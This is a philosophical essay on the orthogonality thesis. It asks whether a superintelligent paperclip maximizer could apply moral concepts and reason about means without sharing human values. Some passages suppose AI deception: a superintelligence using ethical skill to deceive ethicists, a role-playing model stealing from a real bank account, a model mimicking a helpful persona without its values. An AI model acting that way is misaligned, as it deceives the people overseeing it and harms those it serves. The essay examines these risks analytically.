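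Simon Blackburn's reply to McDowell, *Reply: Rule-following and moral realism* (1981), suggests how a machine could apply value-laden concepts without sharing the values. Blackburn thought it unsurprising that the things people react to in a certain way should have nothing else in common, because human reactions are complicated. For example, no neutral description fits everything funny, which he explained by the human sense of humour rather than by a special property of jokes. Blackburn was defending the view that moral words express attitudes. But if cruel acts are united by the reactions of people with a certain outlook, then someone could also predict the use of "cruel" by modelling those reactions, just as a theatre producer with no sense of humour could in principle learn what makes audiences laugh by sitting through enough shows. The outlook would be a very complicated fact about the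 world, but still one that could be modelled.

McDowell could object that people's reactions are sometimes mistaken. Whole communities have come to see that a practice they enjoyed was cruel, and a model of their reactions at the time would not have classed it as cruel. This is a serious objection if the aim is to find out what is cruel, but a paperclip maximizer only needs to know what people will say and do, including how arguments will change their minds.

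Programs already represent aims they do not pursue. A chess program choosing a move for White works out Black's best reply by scoring positions from Black's side, without trying to win for Black. Human outlooks are much harder to represent than the aim of checkmate. Perhaps a machine could represent them properly only if some part of it really cared about cruelty. Even then, the machine could consult that part as a novelist consults a character, and still choose whichever action led to the most paperclips.

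### From moral knowledge to moral motivation

The discussion so far has treated morality as a local custom, like chastity. But if some things really are wrong, a machine clever enough to predict people might also discover that they are wrong, and knowing this might motivate it to act accordingly.

This argument needs two views from moral philosophy. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and, in the form that matters here, true whatever anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) defines moral internalism as the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something is necessarily connected to having a motive, or a reason, to do it. The version about motives is the relevant one for predicting what a machine will do. Externalists hold that any such connection depends on further facts about the person, such as a desire to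 be good.

The mathematician Olle Häggström raised the challenge from moral realism in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), and developed it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). It has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
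3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

Together these imply that a superintelligence would act morally. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. He remarks that the universe would be beautifully benign if it held, because the laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter strives for the good.

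A superintelligence whose only goal is to win at Go shows why the third premise is needed. Häggström takes this example from Müller and Cannon, whose paper he is answering. He points out that the machine could work out that killing all humans would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, and accept this as true, but it would carry on because it cares about Go and not about the Commandments. The same would happen if it learned that the killing would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. Häggström adds that if the true morality were to maximize pleasure, even a moral superintelligence would have strong reasons to replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

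Dung cites a 2020 survey that covered both premises. About 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, roughly 27% would hold both, but the true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists seem more likely than others to be externalists.

Those internalists also mostly believe something weaker than Häggström's third premise. J. L. Mackie attributed the strong version to Plato, whose philosopher-kings could be trusted with unchecked power because seeing the Good would make them pursue it, whatever else they wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers deny that moral motivation always overrides other motives. They allow that a sincere moral judgment may provide only a little motivation, which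 stronger desires can outweigh. A superintelligence might then be slightly reluctant to kill people but do it anyway because its desire to make paperclips was much stronger. The orthogonality thesis would have an exception, since no very intelligent agent could completely lack moral motives, but people would be no safer.

Dung has a more fundamental reply, which he thinks works even if every sincere moral judgment motivates. He argues that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what such judgments cause. Similarly, bachelors are unmarried by definition, but a bachelor can still marry, after which he no longer counts as one. Dung imagines a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitation. Internalism allows this scenario and implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to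 be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

If Dung is right, no single reading of "know" makes both the second and third premises of Häggström's argument true. If knowing a moral truth includes sincerely judging it to be true, and sincere judgment includes being moved, then intelligence alone does not guarantee moral knowledge. If knowing it means only being able to give and defend the right answers, intelligence may well be enough, but internalism no longer implies that the knower will act on them. On the first reading, a superintelligence could fail to know that killing is wrong, which a critic might find odd, but this gap in its knowledge need not stop it from doing anything it wants to do. It could still answer ethical questions just as skillfully, and could even use that skill to deceive ethicists.

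This reply doesn't work against one kind of internalism. McDowell and some other philosophers hold that a sufficiently complete understanding of a situation will reliably motivate whoever has it. On this view a person who remains unmoved has failed to see something, so the claim is about how minds work and not just about when to call something a judgment. It fits naturally with the disentangling argument, since together they imply that anyone who can apply the concept of cruelty must share the outlook behind it and so can't be indifferent to cruelty. But to predict how people will use the word, an agent needs the kind of understanding that Williams's observer has, and she can have it without caring about cruelty. The kind that guarantees motivation is the virtuous person's, and opponents of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a planner needs it.

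### The amoralist

Philosophers test internalism by imagining an amoralist, who seems to make moral judgments but is unmoved by them. Internalists say such a person is insincere or doesn't really understand moral words. R. M. Hare thought amoralists used words like "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge in a remorseful voice that he knows what he did was "wrong".

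Externalists reply that people can easily conceive of sincere amoralists, and they point to real cases. Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and people with depression as commonly cited examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an aid worker who, after twenty years of helping the sick and poor, decides she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to help but no longer feels any pull to, and it is hard to believe that she no longer understands what "ought" means.

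Cases like hers have led some internalists to loosen the connection between moral judgment and motivation. On what they call deferred internalism, a judgment can be genuine without motivating, provided that suitably related judgments do motivate. The aid worker qualifies because her earlier judgments moved her. In a communal version, a person's beliefs count as moral if beliefs with the same content motivate people in that person's community. If a machine could belong to a human community, then on this view it might make genuine moral judgments without caring about any of them. Loosening the connection therefore makes internalism a more plausible account of people like the aid worker, but less useful to a critic of orthogonality.

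### Evidence from psychopathy

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. If psychopaths understood morality as well as anyone but didn't care, they would be real amoralists. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. Others asked people to rank the reasons that bear on a moral decision. Psychopathy correlated only weakly with unusual answers. The correlation was 0.10 for the reasoning tests and 0.16 for the dilemmas, where differences in psychopathy therefore account for less than 3% of the variation in answers.

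Even that small correlation may not reflect a lack of understanding. The researchers treated willingness to sacrifice one person for five as the atypical response, but plenty of moral philosophers would give the same answer. The individual studies also conflict. One study found that psychopathic offenders judged the dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. Another found that psychopaths scored higher than non-psychopaths on a test of moral reasoning.

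Other experiments suggest that psychopaths' moral understanding is incomplete. Children as young as three can tell moral rules from conventional ones. They think it would be all right to talk in class if the teacher allowed it, but not to hit someone. *Psychopaths and blame* describes a small study by James Blair in which psychopaths tended to treat both kinds of rule as binding whatever an authority said. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired judgments about frightening people but had very little effect on judgments about physically hurting them. This is roughly what McDowell would predict, since people who respond weakly to others' fear would have trouble seeing what is wrong with causing it.

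But someone who calls it acceptable to frighten people may know that others disagree. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, covers research that tests for this by asking some people what they personally find acceptable and others what society considers acceptable. People high in psychopathy were less sensitive to moral norms, seemingly because they both understood society's conventions differently and held different personal standards. They were also less willing than others to refrain from acting, which seemed to reflect only a difference in personal standards. So they appear to resemble the amoralist in some respects and to misunderstand morality in others.

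Psychopaths may not even lack empathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarizes a systematic review that found little evidence that people diagnosed with the standard psychopathy checklist differ from others in their capacity for empathy. If they don't differ, they are a poor test of how a lack of feeling affects moral understanding.

Patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, may be a better test. The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that they are counterexamples to internalism. They do well on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral claims match other people's, but they often fail to act on those claims. They also lack the change in skin conductance that emotionally charged stimuli normally produce, which Roskies took as a sign that they were not motivated. Her critics reply that the patients may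 be motivated after all, or may be using moral words only in Hare's inverted-commas sense.

That last reply could be made about any unmoved person, so brain scans and questionnaires are unlikely to settle whether internalism is true. Supporting the orthogonality thesis takes less evidence. If people can classify acts almost normally while caring abnormally little, then classifying and caring are separable to a considerable degree, even in human brains. The evidence does not show that they are completely separable, since a weak correlation across thousands of people doesn't show that any one of them understands everything and cares about nothing. Psychopaths also have poor impulse control, so they are not good examples of an unfeeling but flawless planner. And even if people learn what is wrong with frightening others partly by responding to their fear, a machine might learn the same thing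 in another way.

### Language models and role-play

Language models have taken such a route. They learn mostly by predicting text written by people with a huge variety of outlooks. A current model can usually identify whether an act in a story was cruel and what would have to change for it to be merely tactless. It can also write a speech for a torturer who despises pity, using "soft" and "merciful" as insults where such a speaker would.

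This doesn't refute McDowell. The model learned "cruel" from people who used the word in earnest, not from a neutral description of cruel acts, so he could say that it found the pattern in the only place it is visible. But the model can apply the torturer's outlook and his victim's equally well, and it cannot share both. Like Williams's observer, it can extend a concept to new cases without adopting the values behind it.

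The torturer's speech is weak evidence of the model's own goals, because the request already explains it. A model that cared about people might write the speech for a novelist, and so might one that cared only about pleasing users or one that had no goals at all. Kind words are also weak evidence, because developers train models to speak as a helpful assistant, and a model could learn to produce that character without having the character's values.

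To find out what a model pursues, researchers would have to see what stays the same in its behavior when its instructions and roles change, especially when acting well means giving something up or nobody seems to be watching. Role-play can still be dangerous, because a model that plays a thief while it has access to a real bank account may take the money. But if it stops stealing as soon as someone gives it a different role, theft was probably not its final goal.

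## Does taking the means to an end presuppose a value?

Moral words and moral knowledge do little to support the critic's case, because a planner could use both without caring about morality. Planning itself may be a better place to look for values. Bostrom defines intelligence partly as skill at choosing means to ends, so both sides accept that a superintelligence would have this skill. If choosing means committed an agent to a view about which ends are worth having, even the thinnest kind of rationality would contain a value, and the critic would not have to argue for a richer kind.

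### Hume on reason and passion

Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), gave the classic argument that taking the means to an end does not presuppose a value. He held that people reason in two ways. They compare ideas, as in arithmetic, and they work out causes and effects. Neither moves anyone to act unless they already want something. A merchant adds up what he owes because he wants to pay the debt, and if he wanted nothing that involved money, the total would not interest him. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He argued that reason by itself can neither start an action nor stop one, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason supplies none.

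Hume's second argument was that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent anything, so they can't conflict with the truth. A man's anger is no more a copy of something else than his thirst or his height is. Hume allowed desires to be called unreasonable in only two cases: when they rest on a false belief, as when someone wants a fruit because they wrongly think it is delicious, and when someone chooses means that won't achieve what they want. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the judgment and not in the desire. Without such a mistake, reason cannot condemn any preference, even one for the destruction of the whole world over the scratching of his finger. He would presumably have said the same about preferring the world's destruction to a shortage of paperclips.

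Philosophers often credit Hume with the view that practical rationality consists in taking the means to one's ends, but his text supports this less than one might expect. He discusses people who choose the wrong means because they misjudge causes and effects, but not people who know what would work and still don't do it. He writes that once we see our means are insufficient, our passions yield to reason "without any opposition". Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, notes that an essay by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord may show the usual attribution to be wrong. If it is wrong, Hume had no norm about means and ends, and the modern Humeans who accept one have added it.

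### Two forms of the instrumental principle

Philosophers call this norm the instrumental principle. They state it in two ways, which differ in how much of the sentence "ought" governs.

- Narrow scope: if you intend an end, and believe that some action is a necessary means to it, then you ought to intend that action.
- Wide scope: you ought to make it the case that, if you intend an end and believe that some action is a necessary means to it, you intend that action.

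Let E stand for intending the end, M for intending the means and O for "it ought to be that", and suppose the agent's belief about the means stays fixed. The narrow form is E → O(M), and the wide form is O(E → M). If E is true, O(M) follows from the narrow form but not from the wide form, because an agent can also comply with the wide form by giving up the end.

The difference between the narrow and wide forms matters when the end is wicked. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) mentions a man who has decided to kill someone and needs poison to do so. The narrow form implies that he ought to buy the poison. That is hard to believe, since nobody can create a reason for a murder by deciding to commit one. Under the wide form, he ought either to buy the poison or to call off the murder. He is irrational if he keeps the end but neglects the means, like Jo, the would-be killer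 who did not intend to use the necessary cleaver.

John Broome and R. Jay Wallace both defended wide-scope versions, on which the man ought either to call off the murder or to buy poison. Raz argues that the problem remains, because buying poison is then one way of doing as he ought, so he has some reason to buy it. Broome replied that you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and could avoid it by eating the meal in front of you or by killing yourself, but you plainly have no reason to kill yourself. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz answers that you may well have such a reason, but one so weak that mentioning it would mislead people. Broome had meanwhile stopped claiming that people always have a reason to do what rationality requires. Without that claim, the principle could apply to the poisoner much as the rules of chess apply to a player, who breaks them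 by moving a bishop sideways whether or not he has any reason to follow them.

Whoever is right about the poison, neither form of the principle counts against the end itself.

### Korsgaard's argument

According to Christine Korsgaard, most philosophers agree that people ought to take the means to their ends and argue about whether reason requires anything more, but they don't ask why people ought to do even that. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argues that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone.

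1. The instrumental principle is a norm. It concerns what people ought to do, and does not merely describe what they do.
2. A norm can apply only to someone who is able to violate it.
3. If a person's end is whatever she wants most, and her conduct settles what she wants most, she cannot violate the instrumental principle.
4. So having an end must be something other than wanting it most. It must involve willing the end, which means committing oneself to bringing it about.
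5. Such a commitment can guide a person who feels like abandoning it only if she treats the end as giving her a reason to take the means.
6. So there can be no requirement to take the means unless there are also norms about which ends to adopt.

The lecture *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) explains the first two steps. Suppose psychologists could reliably predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when someone criticizes them. Nobody would infer that reason requires people to do so. A true description of how people behave is therefore not yet a norm, even if it is that people usually take the means to their ends. Korsgaard's other example is the remark "you really ought to see a dentist about that tooth". If it meant only that you would go once you understood the facts, it would be a prediction, like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now.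 A false prediction shows that something unexpected has happened, but not that anyone has been unreasonable.

The third step begins with a woman who intends to save her tooth and knows that only a dentist can do it. She drives to the surgery, panics in the car park and drives home. She seems clearly to have failed to take the means to her end. But if her conduct shows what she wanted most, then she most wanted to avoid the dentist, and driving home was an effective means to that. Korsgaard finds this problem in Hume. He can allow for mistakes, as when someone mixes a martini with white vinegar that she takes for vodka, but her action still makes sense given what she believes. On Hume's account, every apparent failure to take the means is either a mistake like hers or a change of end.

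Korsgaard takes the fourth step from Immanuel Kant, who held that to will something is to set oneself to cause it, and so to use the means. A person can wish for a healthy tooth while doing nothing about it, but she can't will one that way. The fifth step concerns what her commitment must be like to still bind her when she panics in the car park. If saving the tooth were her end only while she felt like pursuing it, it would stop being her end when she panicked. So she must regard saving the tooth as a reason to go in even when all her feelings are against it.

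One could try to avoid all this by saying that it is just a fact that people ought to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard objects that this cannot explain how the principle motivates anyone, since a person might know the fact and still wonder what it had to do with her. Her own explanation is that the principle's authority comes from the agent's autonomy, her power to determine what she does. (Korsgaard argues further that this same power commits every agent to morality.)

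Jean Hampton reached a related conclusion in *The Authority of Reason* (1998). Many Humeans reject moral requirements because they cannot see how the world that science describes could contain an authority that binds people whatever they want. Hampton pointed out that the instrumental principle depends on the same sort of authority. What a person should do to save her tooth depends on her ends, but she should take the means to her ends whether or not she wants to be rational. A Humean who dismisses moral norms as mysterious should therefore dismiss this one too. I think this is a fair complaint against this argument for the Humean view, but it doesn't apply to a consistent sceptic. Someone who rejects both kinds of norm, as Hume himself may have done, can still believe that minds with any goal are possible.

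### Humean and cognitivist replies

The third step is the easiest for a Humean to resist, because a Humean doesn't have to infer a person's ends from her conduct. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Sinhababu distinguishes a desire's strength as a lasting disposition from the force with which it moves someone at a given moment. Over the months, the woman's desire to keep her tooth may be much stronger than her fear, even if the sight of the surgery gives the fear more force for ten minutes. She acts on the momentary force, but her rationality depends on the lasting strengths, so she acts irrationally whether or not she regards her tooth as worth saving. Korsgaard could still ask why the lasting desire should have authority over the momentary one, but the argument that Humeans leave no room for irrationality fails.

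Mark Schroeder's *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) offers a Humean theory of reasons rather than of irrationality. Roughly, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps to explain why doing it would promote the object of one of her desires. That the dentist can save the tooth is a reason for the woman to go in, because she wants to keep the tooth. She has this reason even as she drives away, so she can fail to act on it. On this view the poisoner also has a reason to buy poison, which most people will find hard to accept. Schroeder's reply is that people who deny it are hearing a claim about a weighty reason. He does not think that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it, so a man who longs to commit murder may have only a negligible reason to do so. (Raz borrowed this point about weight for his answer to Broome, though he rejects the theory.)

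Other philosophers accept that choosing an end involves more than desiring it, but doubt the fifth step. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, argues against Korsgaard's idea that choosing an end means accepting a principle about reasons. That idea does look too strong, since people pursue grudges and finish bad novels while believing they have no good reason to.

Wallace locates the fault in a person's beliefs instead. He assumes that nobody can intend to do something without believing it possible. The woman intends to save her tooth, so she believes that she can. She also believes that she can save it only if she intends to see the dentist and, if she is minimally self-aware, that she does not intend to. These three beliefs are incoherent together. Kieran Setiya defends a similar position, on which an intention involves a belief about what one is going to do.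 Philosophers call such accounts cognitivist because they explain a seemingly practical requirement by requirements on belief. If these accounts are right, the instrumental principle requires nothing of a superintelligence beyond coherent beliefs, and coherent beliefs about dentistry or steel don't favour any particular end.

Raz doubts that incoherent beliefs are the real problem. A false belief that something is possible normally does harm by leading people to waste effort on it, but the woman in the car park is making no effort. She might also wrongly believe that she intends to go in, in which case her beliefs would be consistent but her tooth would still be rotting. Cognitivism may therefore explain only part of what is wrong with her.

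Even some philosophers who share Korsgaard's interest in Kant object to the sixth step. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's theory of hypothetical imperatives ("if you want this, do that"), holds that instrumental norms could exist without moral ones. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* argues that Korsgaard's interpretation confuses norms of instrumental reasoning with those of moral reasoning, which Kant had kept separate.

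### Is there a distinct instrumental norm?

Raz thinks there is no separate norm for Korsgaard to explain. He holds that reasons to take means come from the value of what the means lead to, and depend little on the agent's own ends. He imagines a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed her two-year-old, so she also has a reason to buy food, although feeding the child is not one of her ends. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would have an end, but if heaps of paperclips are worthless, that end would give it no reason to do anything.

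Raz agrees that people who neglect the means to their own ends are at fault, even if the neglect turns out for the best, because they are not functioning well as agents. But he argues that people can show the same fault in adopting ends. Weakness of will may keep a teacher who cares about teaching well from writing comments on his students' essays, and it may keep another teacher from caring about teaching even though he believes he ought to. Chronic dithering can also keep people from both adopting ends and pursuing them. Since the same standards apply in both cases, Raz calls instrumental rationality a myth.

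Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, replies that Raz's examples support a less dramatic conclusion. Both teachers fail to follow their own advice. Instrumental rationality could be widened to cover every such failure, however good or bad the advice, and such a failure would still differ from failing to see what is valuable. Sobel compares this to the difference between an invalid argument and a valid argument with a false premise.

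Raz replied to his critics that even the narrower failure is not always irrational. A man may intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years and have no plans for getting there. A smoker may know that the only way to quit is to stop at once, and still be working up the resolve. Raz thinks that when such people do become irrational, they violate general standards of good deliberation, not a rule about means. These examples are a good reason to build some allowance for time into the instrumental principle, but they don't remove Sobel's contrast between ignoring one's own advice and giving oneself bad advice.

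That contrast determines how much Raz's view can help a critic of the orthogonality thesis. In Raz's examples, the capacities people use to choose both means and ends are resolve and decisiveness. A maximizer could have plenty of both, follow its own advice exactly and still be wrong about what is worth making, so even superb capacities of this kind would not ensure that it chose good ends. It would have Sobel's valid argument with a false premise, and the false premise would not make it less productive.

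Sylvan wants to do without instrumental rationality altogether, for different reasons. Sylvan argues that much of what philosophers call taking means is really doing part of something. A child who lays a block while building a toy house is already building the house, not taking a means to it. Other steps, such as buying the blocks, only put the child in a position to start. Sylvan also thinks something is wrong when people do treat their own actions as mere means. The clearest examples are like factory work done only for the incentives, where people have to manipulate themselves into doing something they see no value in. Sylvan calls this alienation and thinks a genuine requirement of rationality would not demand it.

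Sylvan replaces means and ends with acting for the sake of something. A person who goes to the fridge to get some juice makes sense to others because they assume that she values something the juice is for. Without that assumption, her sequence of errands would look maniacal. This nearly implies that taking the means to an end presupposes a value. But Sylvan means the agent's own values, and the theory concerns how an agent's attitudes fit together, not whether they are correct. A paperclip maximizer could bend a piece of wire for the sake of paperclips, since bending the wire is part of making one. A machine that treated everything it did as a mere tool might be alienated in Sylvan's sense, but it would lack the reason alienated people have for working slowly and carelessly, which is that they would rather be doing something else.

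### A maximizer that thinks paperclips worth making

Suppose Korsgaard is right as far as the fifth step, and nothing can will an end without treating it as giving reasons. A rational agent would then have to regard its goal as worth pursuing. This would be a more interesting kind of value-ladenness than the ranking sense, in which a reasoner only needs some goal by which to order its options. But a paperclip maximizer could regard making paperclips as worth pursuing. If a passing impulse inclined it to shut down a production line, it could treat the resulting loss of paperclips as a sufficient reason to keep the line running.

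Someone might object that the paperclip maximizer would then falsely believe that trillions of paperclips are worth making, and that a superintelligence should be able to discover the mistake. If it could keep its goal only by overlooking the mistake, that would count against Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says the maximizer needs no blind spot.

The objection needs more than Korsgaard's argument provides. She does not think an end's worth is a fact independent of agents, so on her view the first five steps do not establish any such fact that the maximizer could overlook. Raz does think value is independent of agents, and he holds that having an end normally involves believing it is worth having. On his view the maximizer would probably be mistaken. But he allows that people can have an end against their better judgment, and a maximizer that discovered its mistake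 might keep its end in the same way. To rule this out, the critic needs the premises Häggström listed, that there are objective truths about which ends are worth having and that knowing them compels an intelligent agent to act on them. Neither premise follows from the instrumental principle.

The sixth step sounds more threatening, because it implies that agents are required to take the means to their ends only if some ends are required. But a philosopher who thinks that no ends are required can accept this and conclude that the maximizer isn't required to buy steel, though it would buy the steel anyway. If some ends are required, the critic still has to show that they exclude paperclips and that an agent without the required ends plans less well.

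### Selecting means without following a norm

All of this assumes that a capable machine would follow the instrumental principle, but it may not have to. Korsgaard herself distinguishes following a principle from merely conforming to it. Someone can believe that P, that if P then Q, and that Q, without noticing the connection. The first two beliefs could even cause the third without her noticing. In neither case has she reasoned her way to Q, because reasoning requires her to put the premises together herself, in the way logic requires.

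By this standard a phone that finds the quickest route to the station is not reasoning about means. It compares journey times and displays the shortest, and it does not regard the station as worth getting to. It is still better at the task than most passengers. A maximizer could work on the same lines. For each plan it would estimate how probable every outcome is, multiply that probability by the number of paperclips in the outcome, and add up the results:

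Expected paperclips from a plan = Σ P(outcome | plan) × paperclips in the outcome

It would then carry out the plan with the highest total. (No real machine could consider every plan, so it would need good ways to find promising ones.) The word "ought" does not appear in this procedure. If a loose wire made the machine carry out the second-best plan, it would have malfunctioned, but it would not have gone against its own judgment the way the woman in the car park did.

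Korsgaard could reply that such a machine does not will anything, and so does not really act. But the machine would be no less skilled. This would cast doubt on the critic's first premise, that high intelligence requires rationality, if "rationality" includes following norms.

Raz observes that members of many animal species pursue ends, consider alternatives, and try again when they fail, although they can't adopt ends for reasons. He warns against treating human beings as animals with some extra abilities, because the extra abilities change how the simpler ones work. People deliberate even about eating and sex, for example, and sometimes decide against them. This is a sensible warning about people, but it is based on the one species we know can both pursue ends and adopt them for reasons, and it doesn't rule out an agent that plans well without deliberating about its ends.

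Long projects may be harder to run without a norm. A machine that manages thousands of furnaces for decades will sometimes drop a task halfway or let one part of its plan interfere with another. To recover, it must be able to compare what it is doing with its plan and treat the difference as something to correct. That begins to look like a standard the machine can judge itself to have violated, which is what Korsgaard asked for. But the standard comes from the plan, and the plan is to make paperclips. A maximizer that noticed it had neglected a furnace and relit it would be following something like the instrumental principle, and would make more paperclips as a result.

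## Can reason condemn a final goal?

A paperclip maximizer that looks after its furnaces satisfies every norm about means, but none of those norms concerns whether paperclips are worth making. A critic of the orthogonality thesis therefore needs an argument about ends. Some philosophers give examples of ends so strange that anyone who had them would seem irrational. Others argue that anyone who acts must value certain things. Still others expect a good enough reasoner to discover for itself what is worth pursuing.

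### Future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a Tuesday-indifferent man, who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. If he had a painful operation due on a Monday in American Samoa, he would gladly fly across the date line to have it in Samoa, where it would already be Tuesday.

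Parfit removed every mistake that might explain the man's preference for the Tuesday operation. The man knows that it will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that the days of the week are a human convention. Parfit still thought the preference irrational. If he was right, reason can condemn at least one pattern of final concern, and Hume was wrong to think that a preference can be unreasonable only when it rests on a mistake.

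Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that people find the man irrational partly because they have not imagined him in enough detail. Richard Chappell sets out her reply, and his answer to it, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). If the man's preferences change at midnight, he works against himself, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. On Monday he arranges the operation and tries to make sure that he can't get out of it, and on Tuesday he tries to escape.

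Street therefore imagines a more consistent agent, Indy, who is still indifferent to Tuesday's pain when Tuesday comes. Because of an odd evolutionary history, each Tuesday he becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Since pain hardly troubles him then, it makes sense for him to schedule it for Tuesdays. He is one of Street's "ideally coherent eccentrics", agents whose values are bizarre but fit together and rest on no false belief. Street thinks that what matters to an agent depends on that agent's own values, so in her view Indy makes no mistake that reason could correct.

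Chappell objects that Indy doesn't really care about Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. To separate the day from his detachment, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. The Tuesday suffering would come from a machine that also made him believe it was Wednesday, so he would feel it in full. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

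Chappell is right that Street has changed the example, but his own version relies entirely on the reader's sense that the choice is crazy. Such intuitions are hard to support with an explanation. Podgorski (2025) points out in *Rationality and Time Bias* that people commonly want their suffering to be in the past and their pleasures to come soon. Common sense approves of some ways of caring about time and not others, yet the difference is surprisingly difficult to justify.

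Even if the intuition is sound, the example does not help a critic of the orthogonality thesis. Parfit wanted to refute the view that all of a person's reasons come from their desires, so the man had to be coherent and well informed. If more knowledge or better planning would have cured him, people who held that view could have explained his irrationality without giving up the view. The example therefore works only if someone can be arbitrarily intelligent and still not care about future Tuesdays. Bostrom can accept all of this, since he allows that the man might have "impeccable instrumental rationality" and still lack some sensitivity to objective reasons.

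Danaher thought that a very skilled planner could not stay indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. This is somewhat plausible for the man whose preferences change at midnight, because he wastes effort working against himself. But he could end the conflict by no longer caring about Tuesday's pain on Tuesdays either, which would make him more eccentric.

Parfit's example therefore supports the claim that good reasoning rules out some final goals (the ends sense of "value-laden") only if good reasoning means substantive rationality. The example is also a poor model for a paperclip maximizer. The man in it seems irrational because he treats similar pains differently for no reason, whereas the maximizer treats a paperclip made on a Tuesday like any other. Anyone who thinks the maximizer's goal is irrational needs a separate argument that paperclips are not worth making.

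### From my agency to yours

Constitutivists hope to reach conclusions about ends without relying on intuitions like these. They hold that certain norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent, much as following the rules is part of playing chess. But people can decline to play chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists must therefore show both that the norms of rationality and morality follow from the nature of agency and that agency, unlike chess, is not optional.

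Korsgaard concluded from the case of the woman and the dentist that there must be some norms about ends. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued for a particular one, that everyone must value humanity.

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons to act.
2. They find reasons in their "practical identities", descriptions under which they value themselves, such as nurse, parent or friend.
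3. A person can give up any one of these identities, but someone who had none would have no reason to do anything.
4. People need some practical identity because they are human, which for Korsgaard means being a creature that reflects and needs reasons. Anyone who acts on her particular identities must therefore value her own humanity.
5. So she must value the humanity of everyone else.

A nurse who gets up at four in the morning because her patients need her could leave nursing. But if she thought it didn't matter whether she had reasons for what she did, being a nurse could hardly give her one. This makes the first four steps fairly attractive as an account of human beings.

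Critics object most to the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's. Even if each person must value her own humanity, it doesn't follow that she must value anyone else's. Similarly, every parent may have to treat their own child as special without treating all children that way. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public, as Wittgenstein argued language is. If you shout at a stranger to stop hurting you, he can't hear your words as mere noise, because he understands that you are giving him a reason.

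He does understand that, but he can understand your reason without accepting it as his own, just as a poker player can understand why her opponent wants her to fold. G. A. Cohen made a related objection in the same book, with an ideal Mafioso who takes his reasons from a code of strength and honour and feels bound to kill when the code demands it. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso has a real obligation to follow his code, but thought he had a deeper one to give it up, which he would discover if he reflected far enough. Whether he would discover it depends on whether valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing his victims', which the example doesn't settle.

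Alan Gewirth tried to derive morality from agency through rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* traces the argument to his book *Reason and Morality* (1978). He stated it in the first person because it concerns what each agent has to accept from its own point of view.

1. I act for purposes that I regard as good by some standard, which need not be a moral one.
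2. I need freedom and well-being to succeed at almost anything, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. So I must claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them away.
4. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
5. So every agent has the same right, and I ought to respect theirs as well as my own.

Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. Bauhn explains that Gewirth derived it from the generic features of agency and a requirement of consistency. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth states that the rights in the third step are only prudential, since the agent claims them for its own purposes. They become moral when the agent has to grant them to everyone else.

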